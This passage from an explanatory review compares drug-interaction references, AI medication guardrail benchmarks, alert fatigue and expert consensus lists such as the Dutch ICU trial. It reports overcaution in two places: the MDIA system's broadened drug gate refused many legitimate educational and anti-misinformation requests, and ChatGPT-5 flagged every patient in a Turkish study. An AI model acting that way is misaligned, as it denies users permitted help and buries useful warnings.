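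The researchers next had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write an explanation for every label. They told it that the labels were "verified CLINICAL GROUND TRUTH" and that it should not "second-guess, criticize, or argue against them". These instructions kept the explanations consistent with the key, but the researchers lost a chance to find doubtful labels.

Khosravi and colleagues trained their guardrails on these explanations. They then tried two kinds of further training separately on each model. One taught the model to write out a check of every risk before its verdict, and the other rewarded it for naming the right risks. They tested the models on 729 scenarios about 11 drugs that were not in the training data. The table shows how often six of the models flagged a prescription that the key labelled safe.

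| Model | Before training | Trained on explanations | With written checks | With rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 24.6% | 17.1% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.7% | 16.0% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 20.3% | 13.1% | 27.5% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 56.4% | 15.4% | 16.9% | 40.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 38.6% | 26.0% | 17.4% | 16.3% |

Training reduced false alarms for most of these models. It did not for Qwen3-4B, but that model missed a quarter of the unsafe prescriptions before training and only 3% with written checks. Qwen3-14B with written checks had the highest accuracy of any model, 94.5%, and missed 4% of the unsafe prescriptions.

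The models had clearly learned to apply the key's rules to new drugs, but they did less well on records of real patients. Khosravi and colleagues tested the guardrails on records from three public collections, labelled using fixed rules and a different interaction database, DDInter. On adverse event reports sent to the FDA, Qwen3-14B with written checks flagged 95.6% of the patients whom the rules labelled safe after training, compared with 67.4% before. On hospital records, the figure rose from 57.5% to 97.9%.

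The researchers suggest that the models learned to treat a detailed record as a sign of danger because the invented patients were too simple. They also warn that the rule-based labels are noisy. The patients, the amount of missing information and the answer key all changed at once, so the results cannot show how much of the increase came from the new key.

### What agreement between annotators shows

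Five medical students checked 507 of the MedGuardBench scenarios. They labelled the scenarios without seeing the benchmark's labels, then reviewed those labels. A senior reviewer helped settle disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98 for the safe-or-unsafe verdict and averaged 0.84 across the 17 types of risk.

These figures suggest that the scenarios are clear and that trained readers interpret them the same way. They don't show that Drugs.com and DrugBank agree, or that either is right. The students judged finished scenarios, and people who have learned the same rule can agree perfectly even if the rule is mistaken. Khosravi and colleagues also made high agreement likely by asking for cases with decisive risks and by revising their prompt to correct labelling errors that annotators had found in an earlier trial of 180 profiles.

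To learn about the sources, the researchers could count how many of the 1,226 interaction scenarios involve an interaction that both documents list, and how often the documents agree on its severity. They could do the same for the safe scenarios that include other drugs.

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges even more varied sources. It tests AI systems on whole online consultations, from the first questions to the prescription and follow-up. Its knowledge base combines interaction tables from drug labels and guidelines with statistics on which drugs doctors prescribe together, and clinicians reviewed the result. Prescribing statistics are an awkward source for safety checks, since doctors may often prescribe a harmful pair together or avoid a harmless one because of an old warning.

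The paper analyzes disagreements about the questions a doctor should ask and about diagnoses, but not about interactions. Qiao and colleagues compared their automated safety check with clinicians on 200 cases and found a kappa of 0.82. However, the comparison covered which of the knowledge base's rules a prescription broke, so it does not test the rules themselves.

A single disputed label could have a large effect on this benchmark, because its scoring rules cap a model's overall score at 0.45 out of 1 if it prescribes even one drug combination with a major interaction in the whole test. The published scores seem to leave out this cap, since all 19 models prescribed some combinations with severe interactions but the best scored 0.81.

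### Four ways to handle a disputed key

Researchers can score a system against several references and report the range. For the model that copies Micromedex, precision would be 100% with Micromedex as the key and as low as 17% with Lexicomp, so readers would know not to trust either number alone. If one model beats another with every key, the choice of key does not explain its lead. But the range does not show which end is closer to the truth, and it depends on which references the researchers include. If all of them omit the same dangerous pair, every score in the range will be too high for a model that misses it.

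Another option is to score only the pairs on which the references agree. In the anticoagulant data, this would leave 39 of the 107 shared pairs, or 3% of all 1,143 pairs. Perfect copies of Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com would all score 100%, so the test would be fair to each of them. However, it would not show how a system behaves on the pairs where its choice of reference matters most. It would also reveal little about needless warnings, because none of the 39 pairs is minor. Khosravi and colleagues used a related approach when they tested their models on pairs from DDInter. They left out the 250 pairs rated minor and compared major and moderate interactions with pairs that had no interaction. This removed the borderline cases within DDInter, but not its conflicts with other databases.

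Researchers can instead keep the disputed pairs as a separate set. They would report accuracy on the 39 agreed pairs. For the other 68, they could check, for example, whether the system gives the same answer each time and whether at least one reference supports it. This keeps the difficult cases in the test without assuming that they have one right answer. But a single "disputed" label doesn't show why the references conflict, which may be because of an outdated entry for one pair and a real difference in judgement for another. The sets also depend on the choice of references. Adding a fourth could move pairs from the agreed set to the disputed one, which would change both scores even if the system stayed the same.

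Graded labels keep all the pairs in one test. The simplest version labels each pair with the share of references that rate it major. Atorvastatin with dabigatran would get one third, so a model that flagged it would earn a third of a point. With this method, the copy of Micromedex would have an average precision between 45% and 53%, and the copy of Lexicomp between 76% and 86%. The gap is narrower than with a single key, but the method still favours systems that agree with the majority, which can be wrong. The average also doesn't show whether the other references rated the pair just below major or as needing no action.

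All of these methods are easier to apply if researchers publish each of the system's answers with the rating, edition and date from every reference they used. Blotske and colleagues have posted their scenarios online, and Khosravi and colleagues are releasing theirs, so other researchers could add ratings from more references and score the models again. Ceylan and colleagues offer their data on request, which someone could use to check how many of the 349 unlisted alerts have support in Micromedex or other references.

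## Flag whatever any reference flags

A guardrail that checks one reference misses whatever that reference omits. The union rule avoids many of these misses by flagging a pair if any reference flags it. Builders can query several references for each pair or merge them into one table beforehand.

### Why miss anything?

A missed interaction can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually takes up about a minute of a prescriber's time. *DART*, which describes the Italian checker built on language models, calls high recall (finding nearly all the real interactions) essential to patient safety for this reason. Suppose only one extra warning in 10,000 saved a life. At a minute each, 10,000 warnings would take 167 hours, or about a month of one person's working time, which most hospitals would accept.

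The gain in coverage is large because most listed pairs appear in only one reference. Kontsioti and colleagues found gaps in the BNF, the Thesaurus and Micromedex that are hard to justify clinically, and checking all three would have covered every gap. Hecker and colleagues, who compared three references on German patients with multiple sclerosis, advise clinicians to use more than one. A busy pharmacist may not have time to read and reconcile three reports for every patient, but software can search every source at once.

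The rule still misses any pair that all the references omit. The rest of the argument assumes that builders can combine the references without losing or distorting entries, and that the only drawback of each extra warning is the minute it takes to read.

### Merging the sources

In 2015, Ayvaz, Horn and colleagues merged fourteen public sources of interaction data. According to their working notes in dbmi-pitt's online archive, *public-PDDI-analysis*, they matched drug names by converting each one to its DrugBank identifier, replaced classes such as statins with lists of individual drugs, and removed duplicates such as "A with B" and "B with A".

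KEGG, a Japanese database, returned 519,193 interaction records, but the researchers dropped 478,653 of them (92%) because they could not match both drugs to DrugBank. Removing duplicates left 20,647 pairs. The dropped records must also have included many duplicates, so the researchers lost fewer distinct pairs than these figures suggest, but a merged table can clearly lack much of what its sources contain. The researchers also filed a combined antibiotic, sulfamethoxazole with trimethoprim, under sulfamethoxazole alone. A guardrail using their table could therefore miss a warning for a patient who takes only trimethoprim. They checked a sample of the matched records by hand and found no errors, but the sample did not include records they had failed to match.

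*An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (Diadkina, 2025) combined DrugBank with FDA label data on how much one drug changes the body's exposure to another. The matching started with identical names, then used nearly identical spellings, synonyms and manual checks, and it matched 86.4% of the names in the label data. Of the 3,779 label records, 1,748 (46%) report no change in exposure. A union rule that treated every entry as a flag would turn this evidence of no interaction into warnings.

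*DDInter* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a free database of 236,834 interacting drug pairs, drawn from published studies, drug labels and an earlier statistical analysis. The database matches drug names using a list of synonyms, and keeps separate records for different routes, such as tablets and creams, because the interactions may differ. It lists interactions between citalopram and 905 other drugs, almost half of those in the database. The current version, DDInter 2.0, has grown to 302,516 interactions.

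A merged table can be much larger still. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years*, a Danish study that followed Ayvaz and colleagues' approach, combined 15 databases into a table of 2,558,568 unique interactions, about eleven times as many as the first version of DDInter. The sources overlapped little, partly because some covered only one area, such as HIV or cancer drugs.

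One of the Danish sources was TWOSIDES, which lists pairs that are statistically associated with side effects. *HiRef* (2025), a paper on software that recommends medicines, notes that many of the combinations TWOSIDES labels as adverse appear in real hospital prescriptions. The researchers left the count of these pairs out of their main results because they thought it might not be a meaningful measure of safety. Doctors do sometimes prescribe dangerous combinations, so the prescriptions do not prove that the labels are wrong. But under the union rule, a pair is flagged even if only the source with the lowest standard of evidence lists it.

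Old sources cause a similar problem. The Danish study also included NDF-RT, an American government drug terminology that several medication apps had used to check interactions. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* reports that the interaction data would soon be removed from NDF-RT. Once a source is no longer updated, entries copied from it can keep triggering warnings that no editor is responsible for correcting.

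### The highest rating wins

A merged table needs one severity rating for each pair, and a common shortcut is to keep the highest. Somogyi-Végh and colleagues did this in their study of Hungarian outpatients whenever several alerts appeared for the same pair. The effect can be large when several references are merged. Shareef and colleagues report that apixaban with diclofenac is minor in Lexicomp, moderate in Drugs.com and major in Micromedex, so the merged rating would be major.

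If three references give a pair the ratings *a*, *b* and *c*, the merged rating is max(*a*, *b*, *c*). Whenever the references differ, this is higher than at least one of their ratings. Adding a fourth reference could raise the merged rating but not lower it. The three references in the anticoagulant study differed on 68 of their 107 shared pairs, so the merged rating would be higher than at least one of theirs on all 68. In Kontsioti and colleagues' data, at least 82% of the shared pairs would be rated critical, although all three references rated only 25% of them that way.

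The rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. Stockley's and Drugs.com both rated the interaction between citalopram, an antidepressant, and fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, as severe because of the risk of dangerous heart rhythms. Hecker and colleagues cite clinical studies in which patients who took fingolimod with this type of antidepressant had no more abnormal heart tracings than patients who took fingolimod alone. If Stockley's lowered its rating in response, the merged rating would remain severe until Drugs.com did the same.

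Evidence that a pair is safe has no effect either. MediQ distinguishes pairs with no known interaction from pairs that its staff have not assessed. The union rule doesn't use this distinction, which could help a guardrail weigh a warning that only one other reference gives.

Keeping the highest rating requires putting the references on one scale, and the result is not always cautious. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* put ratings from WebMD and Drugs.com on a scale from 0 (unknown) to 4 (contraindicated). If one reference rated a pair "unknown" and the other "minor", the highest rating would be "minor", even though the unknown outcome could be serious.

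Xiong and colleagues had at least two hospital pharmacists review each interaction entry in DDInter and assign a severity, with a third joining them when they disagreed. The researchers explain that too many warnings would make the database less useful. The pharmacists rated 17% of the pairs major, 61% moderate and 4% minor, and left the rest as unknown. This method allows a rating to go down as well as up, but it replaces the references' judgements with those of one hospital's pharmacists, which is closer to writing a new reference than to applying the union rule.

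### How many flags the rule adds

Hecker and colleagues' data show what happens when a check covers the drugs real patients take. The published totals and overlaps are enough to calculate how many pairs appear in only one reference.

| | Stockley's | Drugs.com | MediQ | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs listed | 706 | 923 | 1,161 | 1,684 |
| Pairs in no other reference | 163 | 260 | 473 | 896 |
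| Severe pairs (highest rating if combined) | 264 | 133 | 10 | 336 |
| Severe pairs in no other reference | 47 | 23 | 0 | 70 |

The union of the three lists has 45% more pairs than MediQ, the longest, and more than twice as many as Stockley's. Stockley's and Drugs.com together list 1,211 pairs. MediQ adds another 473, none of them severe, and raises at most four of the existing pairs to severe. Adding MediQ would therefore barely change what a guardrail flags if it acts only on severe pairs, but would give it 39% more to flag if it acts on every listed pair.

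Of the 336 pairs that at least one reference rated severe, 271 got that rating from only one. For 70 of these, the other two references had no entry, so flagging them fills a gap. For the remaining 201, at least one other reference listed the pair and gave it a lower rating. Most of these 271 warnings therefore override a lower rating in another reference, which is harder to defend than filling a gap.

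Most of the severe pairs that patients took often were also severe in only one reference (38 of the 43 pairs taken by at least three patients). Twenty-one patients took the most common pair, aspirin with the anticoagulant enoxaparin, which Drugs.com rated severe and the other two references rated moderate. Paracetamol with ibuprofen, two ordinary painkillers, was severe in Stockley's, mild in MediQ and absent from Drugs.com. One woman who took 19 drugs had 70 interacting pairs under the union rule, 22 of them severe.

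The increase depends on the references. In Fung and colleagues' prescription data, First DataBank alone would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions. Adding Multum and Micromedex would have raised that to at least 145, the number for Micromedex alone, and at most 254, if no two alerts overlapped. At a minute per alert, reading them would take between 2.4 and 4.2 hours per 1,000 prescriptions, compared with 25 minutes for First DataBank alone.

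### What clinicians do with the alerts

Clinicians already override most interaction alerts, proceeding despite the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0–86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Another review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites an earlier study with a similar range, 49% to 96%, and a median of 87%.

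A clinician who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92.2%. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did what they said, about 60% of the overrides followed the advice. But some doctors may have picked the first plausible reason on the menu, and the override records can't show whether the monitoring took place.

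A better measure is the share of overrides that were inappropriate. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, this share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to support any general estimate. They also found no consistent measure of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts.

The direct evidence that more alerts make clinicians miss important ones is suggestive but weak. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes research by Ancker and colleagues in which providers paid less attention to each alert when there were more per patient encounter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received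 fewer than ten. But the study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and surveyed them only once, and wards with many alerts may also have sicker patients and busier staff.

Habit is a plausible explanation. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically, including true ones. At one large academic medical centre described in the shared decision support review, providers received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four useful alerts per admission.

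The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept all four useful alerts, one alert in three would have been useful instead of one in twelve. Providers accepted the new version more readily.

*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes that clinicians typically prefer automatic alerts to looking up interactions themselves. It lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the reasons they override alerts. Flagging every pair that any reference flags would probably make alerts less relevant, since the pairs this adds tend to have weaker evidence.

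Few studies have measured the most important outcome, the effect on patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01–4.27). They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (0.86, 0.56–1.34), though the interval includes both a substantial benefit and some harm. These studies did not test the union rule directly, but they give little reason to expect that more alerts of the same kind would protect patients.

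A false alarm may do more than waste a minute, because each extra alert may add to fatigue and make clinicians less likely to act on the others. Suppose a hospital that shows only severe pairs switches from Stockley's to the union of Hecker and colleagues' three references, which raises the number of severe pairs from 264 to 336. Even if the 72 new pairs were as dangerous and as common as the old ones, the hospital would prevent more harm only if the chance that a clinician acts on a warning fell by less than 21% (1 − 264/336). If the new pairs were less dangerous, the drop would have to be even smaller.

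### When software reads the flags first

Software doesn't tire, so a guardrail can process the last of 1,684 pairs exactly as it processed the first. That removes one objection to the union rule, but the guardrail still has to do something with each flag. Blocking every prescription that involved a severe pair would affect 35% of Hecker and colleagues' patients under the union rule, compared with 2% using MediQ alone. Some of those patients would wait for medicines they need.

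Adding references doesn't give the guardrail more information about the patient. Khosravi and colleagues found that a guardrail without the patient's profile "fires on the drug, not the patient". It could flag a general risk but could not identify the reason it applied to that person. A union table has the same limitation, and more pairs trigger a flag.

An AI system can also become too cautious when a drug check runs too often. *MDIA* designed its drug gate for writing tasks, such as translating a leaflet that recommends the diarrhoea drug loperamide to a patient with a fever, because loperamide can be dangerous in infectious diarrhoea. When *MDIA* extended the gate to every type of task, the score fell by 13.8 percentage points on 50 of the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI drew from clinicians' conversations.

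The wider gate made the system refuse too many educational requests and requests to counter misinformation, so the developers limited the gate to documents that direct a patient's care, such as translated prescriptions and discharge handouts. They explicitly excluded requests such as one for talking points to use with a colleague who thinks vaccines cause autism.

The size of the fall in the score is uncertain. The developers put the standard error of a score on 50 tasks at about 7 points, so the 13.8-point fall is only about twice the standard error. Another change seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 tasks but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525, and the developers now require a full run before they adopt any change. They report no full run for the broad gate. For the narrow gate, they report a gain of 2.2 points on the full set, which is about the size of the noise on that set.

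The experiment changed when the gate ran, not how many references it used, so it is only indirect evidence about the union rule. Still, the refusals it describes are a plausible risk for any check that triggers more often. *MDIA* also cites a 2025 evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which a language model detected every case with a medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9%. The main failure was applying guidelines without regard to the patient's circumstances, which a longer list of flags would not have fixed.

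The people who receive the guardrail's warnings can still tire of them. A pharmacist who handles its escalations faces the same flood of alerts as a prescriber, and a patient who reads 22 severe warnings may stop taking a drug that matters. Builders could have the guardrail search every reference but show only the warnings that meet a stricter test. This would spare the reader, but which warnings get through would then depend on that test. If the test were run by a language model that warns about every patient, as ChatGPT-5 did in the Turkish study, it would filter out too little.

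## Alert only on pairs that experts agree about

A panel of experts can provide that stricter test by agreeing on a list of drug pairs, and the guardrail then alerts only on those pairs.

### What a panel can weigh

The union rule depends only on whether any reference flags a pair. A panel of experts can also consider how good the evidence is, how often patients take the two drugs together, and whether the doctor could prescribe something else. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013), Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues searched 20 years of literature for such considerations and put them to a panel. The panel gave most weight to five: the severity of the interaction, its probability, the work of managing it, the patient's characteristics and the supporting evidence. One panellist argued that a pair should count as more severe when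 an easy alternative exists, since there is then less reason to accept any risk.

A short list also keeps the number of alerts low, which gives prescribers more time to read each one. Somogyi-Végh and colleagues combined two American consensus lists, adapted them to the drugs sold in Hungary, and searched a national prescription database for the resulting 19 interactions. Pharmacies dispensed these combinations 172,000 to 186,000 times a year, or about once per 1,000 prescriptions. Fung and colleagues compared three databases, and even the one with the fewest alerts would have produced 25 per 1,000. The Hungarian count is too low for a strict comparison because it covers only drugs dispensed at the same time and leaves out rarely used ones.

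### Two American lists

In 2010 the US government office for health information technology commissioned work on reducing the burden of alerts. According to a federal summary of the first list of high-priority interactions, clinicians and system designers disagreed about which warnings to show, and liability was a concern. Phansalkar, Desai and Bell published that list in *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2012).

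The criteria study, part of the same project, lists the organisations represented on its 15-member panel. Six members came from academic medical centres and five from companies that sell drug references, including First DataBank, Multum and Lexicomp. Two worked for health systems that maintain their own drug data, one for the FDA and one for a pharmacists' professional society. The members were unpaid and discussed the criteria in recorded calls and on an online forum.

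The panel for the high-priority list had a similar mix of members. According to *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, the panel considered the severity ratings in several references along with the consequences of each interaction, the factors that make patients more prone to harm and the available alternatives.

The final list has 15 interactions, most of them between groups of drugs. They make 360 pairs from 86 ingredients when written out as individual drugs. The table in the Bangladeshi phone app has more than 500 times as many pairs.

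*Drug-drug interactions that should be non-interruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* gives the second list, 33 interactions between drug classes that do not justify interrupting a prescriber. Software can still show them in the background. The panel that agreed on the list included specialists in medicine, pharmacy, pharmacology and clinical computing from universities and vendors. At one institution, these 33 interactions made up 36% of the interactions displayed.

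Most pairs in a large reference are on neither list, so a builder who adopts both still has to decide what to do with the rest.

### How record systems followed the lists

An international comparison published in 2018 found that electronic record systems gave warnings for most of the high-priority interactions. Only three of the 33 low-priority interactions triggered active alerts, all in American systems, and most of these alerts did not interrupt the prescriber. The systems were broadly consistent with both lists, though this doesn't show that the lists caused the match. References also disagree much less about the pairs that a panel ranks highest. Fung and colleagues found that three commercial databases covered nearly all the alerts from the government's list.

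The comparison also found that most systems made the high-priority warnings easy to override. Clinicians overrode between 56.7% and 83.3% of the alerts that required them to act, which is not clearly better than the average for interaction alerts. Some of those overrides may have been appropriate, but putting a pair on an expert list does not ensure that clinicians follow the warning, especially if the same screen shows hundreds of others.

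### A panel and four references

An Australian teaching hospital compared references with a panel before it switched on its interaction alerts. *Evaluation of Clinical Relevance of Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts Prior to Implementation* (2018) describes how researchers entered the medicines of 78 discharged patients into a training copy of the prescribing software, which used the Australian reference MIMS. The software would have produced 147 severe alerts from 45 different drug pairs.

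The researchers looked up those pairs in Stockley's, Micromedex and YouScript. All four references agreed that eight of the 45 pairs were severe, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03, which is close to chance agreement. The score is low partly because the researchers chose only pairs that MIMS rated severe, which left out any pair that all four references might have agreed was moderate or mild.

Five experts then reviewed 13 of the alerts: two clinical pharmacologists, two pharmacists and a geriatrician. They saw the six patients' histories and drug charts, along with the ratings and literature summaries from all four references. Each gave an independent opinion before an open discussion, and at least four had to agree. They reached agreement on 12 alerts:

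| Decision | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Always show | 5 |
| Show only in certain circumstances | 4 |
| Leave out | 3 |
| No agreement | 1 |

For example, the panel wanted a warning about the anticoagulants enoxaparin and warfarin only if a blood test showed that the patient's blood was already clotting too slowly. None of the five policies, in its simplest form, would produce that rule, because each treats the pair the same way for every patient. A guardrail with access to the test result could apply the rule.

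The panel's 12 out of 13 isn't directly comparable with the references' eight out of 45, because the tasks were different. The references counted as agreeing only if their separately assigned severity ratings matched, while the panellists decided whether to show an alert, and could persuade each other and attach conditions. Thirteen alerts is also a small sample. The study shows that a panel can turn conflicting ratings into usable rules, but not that the rules are right, because nobody tracked what happened to patients.

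### Downgrading 477 alerts

A panel can also remove warnings that other experts would keep. At Cambridge University Hospitals in England, the record system triggered 846 different interaction warnings in November 2015. Senior pharmacists reviewed them using Stockley's and proposed downgrading 477 to moderate, which would stop them from appearing. A pharmacist in the United States checked those 477 in three American databases: Lexicomp, Micromedex and Facts & Comparisons (Hermes-DeSantis, Cadman and colleagues, *When is a drug interaction, not a drug interaction*).

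The three databases gave the same rating to only 85 of them (18%). Of those 85, they listed no interaction for 68 and rated two as moderate and 15 as major.

The poster counts all 85 as agreement to downgrade, but the 15 major ratings are evidence against downgrading. Ratings from all three databases supported downgrading for only 70 interactions. The databases differed on the other 392, but not all of those differences are objections. If one database rated a pair moderate and the other two didn't list it, the ratings differed but none was evidence against downgrading.

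The 15 major interactions deserve the most attention. They are only 3% of the proposed changes, but the hospital would have hidden warnings that all three American databases rated as major. The Cambridge pharmacists may have had good reasons to hide them, such as routine monitoring at their hospital. A builder who adopts a panel's list could check for the same kind of omission and ask the panel to explain each missing pair that every reference rates as major.

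### Choosing a list for intensive care

The best evidence on consensus lists comes from intensive care in the Netherlands. Dutch hospitals check drug interactions against the G-standard, a national database originally written for patients outside hospital. An alert could be more useful in intensive care because patients there often have failing kidneys or livers and take many drugs, or less useful because staff monitor them continuously and can catch some harms early.

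Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues used a Delphi procedure in *Improving medication safety in the Intensive Care by identifying relevant drug-drug interactions* (2020). In this procedure, experts answer a questionnaire separately, then discuss the results and score again. Seven years of drug records from six intensive care units contained 216 different interactions from the G-standard. The panel assessed the 73 that had occurred at least 100 times, then the 75 rarer ones with a high severity rating. The researchers dropped the other 68.

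They invited 30 experts, mostly intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists. Each expert scored each interaction from 1 to 5:

1. The effects are negligible.
2. Routine monitoring will limit the harm.
3. Extra monitoring or a change in dose or timing can limit the harm.
4. The harm can be substantial but is acceptable and treatable.
5. Doctors should preferably avoid the combination.

An interaction counted as relevant if the most common score was 3 or higher. Agreement was low if more than 10% of the scores were 1 or 2 and more than 10% were 5. The panel discussed each low-agreement interaction for about five minutes, then scored it again.

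| | Common interactions | Rarer, severe interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed | 73 | 75 | 148 |
| Low agreement after the questionnaire | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Low agreement after the meeting | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Relevant | 25 | 61 | 86 |
| Not relevant | 43 | 10 | 53 |

Most of the common interactions were not relevant. The common interactions produce most of the alerts, so removing a few dozen entries could sharply reduce alerts.

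The panel's choices also depended on what intensive care staff already do. None of the eight interactions that can disturb blood salts such as potassium counted as relevant, and only five of the 17 that can cause bleeding did. But all 37 interactions for which the G-standard advises measuring drug levels counted as relevant, because measuring them requires an extra test.

This makes the list poorly suited to patients at home. An AI system that used it to renew prescriptions would ignore every interaction that disturbs potassium levels, even though its patients might go months without a blood test. David Juurlink, the Toronto physician, named one such combination, ACE inhibitors with potassium-retaining diuretics, as a regular cause of hospital admissions.

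### The Dutch trial

The researchers then tested the list in nine Dutch intensive care units between September 2018 and September 2019. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the study's stepped-wedge design. All nine units started under their usual arrangements, and one more switched to the new alerts each month, in random order, until all had switched. The researchers chose this design because they thought it unethical to take alerts away from units that already had them.

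Five units had used interaction alerts for four to six years. When they switched, the software stopped showing alerts that the panel had judged irrelevant but kept those it had not assessed. The other four units had no interaction alerts before the trial and got only those on the panel's list. Each unit could make small changes to its list in the first month.

The main outcome was the number of high-risk combinations that patients received per 1,000 drug administrations. The analysis included 9,887 patients:

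| | Usual arrangements | Tailored alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,353 | 5,534 |
| High-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations (mean) | 35.6 | 26.2 |

The unadjusted difference is 26%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the units and between their patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5–18%). From a starting rate of 35.6 per 1,000 administrations, that is about four fewer combinations. The effect is clear but smaller than the 20% the researchers expected when they planned the trial.

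*Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023), a doctoral thesis on the project, also reports better monitoring of patients and shorter stays in intensive care. These results matter because the main outcome counts exposure to combinations the panel defined as high risk, rather than injuries. A reduction therefore shows that doctors followed the panel more often, but not that the panel picked the right pairs. A shorter stay is closer to a benefit patients would notice, although many other things affect it.

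The trial is weaker evidence for cutting alerts than it first appears. The change removed alerts in five units but added them in the other four. The overall result combines the two, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from cutting irrelevant warnings and how much from giving doctors warnings for the first time. Everyone also knew which units had switched. The units received two reports comparing their interaction rates with those of other units, and their doctors had training on the new alerts, which may have changed prescribing too.

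What the trial does show is that a short, tailored list can reduce risky prescribing in practice. That is more than any trial has shown for the union rule, and it contrasts with the eight controlled studies that Holbrook and colleagues reviewed, in which alerts had no significant effect on harmful interactions. (Those studies measured a harder outcome, so the results don't conflict.)

The evidence applies only partly to AI systems. The tailored alerts were meant to work by saving doctors' attention, so the result matters mainly when a person reads the guardrail's warnings. The trial also did not test how to resolve conflicts between references, because the panel chose all its pairs from one reference, the G-standard.

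### Panels disagree too

Experts can differ as much as references do. In *Relevance of drug-drug Interaction in the ICU*, Askari, Eslami and colleagues asked five intensive care doctors and four pharmacists at a Dutch hospital to rate 53 drug interactions. The pharmacists considered 55% relevant and the doctors 30%. The two groups agreed on only 23 of the 53, so two doctors and two pharmacists met for two and a half hours to settle the other 30. They judged 24 of those relevant, which brought the final list closer to the pharmacists' view.

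Supporters can reply that panel members, unlike references, can talk to each other. Discussion greatly increased agreement in the three intensive care panels that reported results before and after it. The third panel, described in *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, consisted of seven senior German pharmacists who assessed interactions involving drugs such as antibiotics.

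| Panel | Interactions | Agreement at first | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askari and colleagues, one Dutch hospital | 53 | 43% | 100% |
| Bakker and colleagues, Dutch national panel | 148 | 72% | 94% |
| German pharmacists | 88 | 59% | 93% |

Bakker and colleagues also found no difference between doctors' and pharmacists' assessments in their larger panel, so the split at one hospital may not be typical.

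High agreement can depend on a loose definition, though. Suppose 20 members of the Dutch national panel scored an interaction, and nine gave it a 2 while eleven gave it a 3. The panel would be almost evenly split on whether the interaction needs more than routine monitoring, which determines whether an alert appears. But because nobody gave it a 5, the scores would count as agreement and the interaction would go on the list. A builder should therefore ask for the full distribution of scores as well as the final verdict.

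Two panels can also reach different verdicts, even when both are Dutch and judging for intensive care. Askari and colleagues' panel judged the interaction between potassium-retaining diuretics and ACE inhibitors or similar drugs to be relevant. The later national panel found no relevant interactions among those that disturb the blood's salts, a group that probably includes this one. A consensus list reduces disagreement within one group of experts, but a guardrail that uses another group's list may still behave differently.

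The Australian study cites an earlier panel that reviewed 86 frequently overridden alerts and could not agree to remove any of them. The Australian researchers attribute their own success to open discussion and real patient cases, which earlier panels often lacked. That is plausible, but they did not test a panel without those features.

### Lists age

The two American lists that Somogyi-Végh and colleagues adapted included no interactions for the newer anticoagulants, such as apixaban and rivaroxaban. Use of these drugs was rising steeply in Hungary, so the researchers added two interactions themselves.

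They also drew up a second list of 20 interactions that are more debated but potentially serious. It included opioids with benzodiazepines, and clarithromycin with colchicine, a gout drug. The FDA had identified 117 deaths from colchicine poisoning at normal doses, and 60 of those patients were also taking clarithromycin. A guardrail that followed only the original lists would have missed both combinations.

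A short list is at least easier to update than a large reference. At the Dutch panel's pace of five minutes per interaction, experts could discuss all 15 American high-priority interactions in 75 minutes, or all 148 Dutch ones in about 12 hours. Maintaining the list takes more work. Phansalkar and colleagues' panel warned that someone must keep reviewing the literature, and that a hospital may have to recheck its list whenever the vendor updates the underlying database. Many hospitals do not have the staff for this. A guardrail's developer could do the work once for all its customers, but would then be maintaining a reference of its own.

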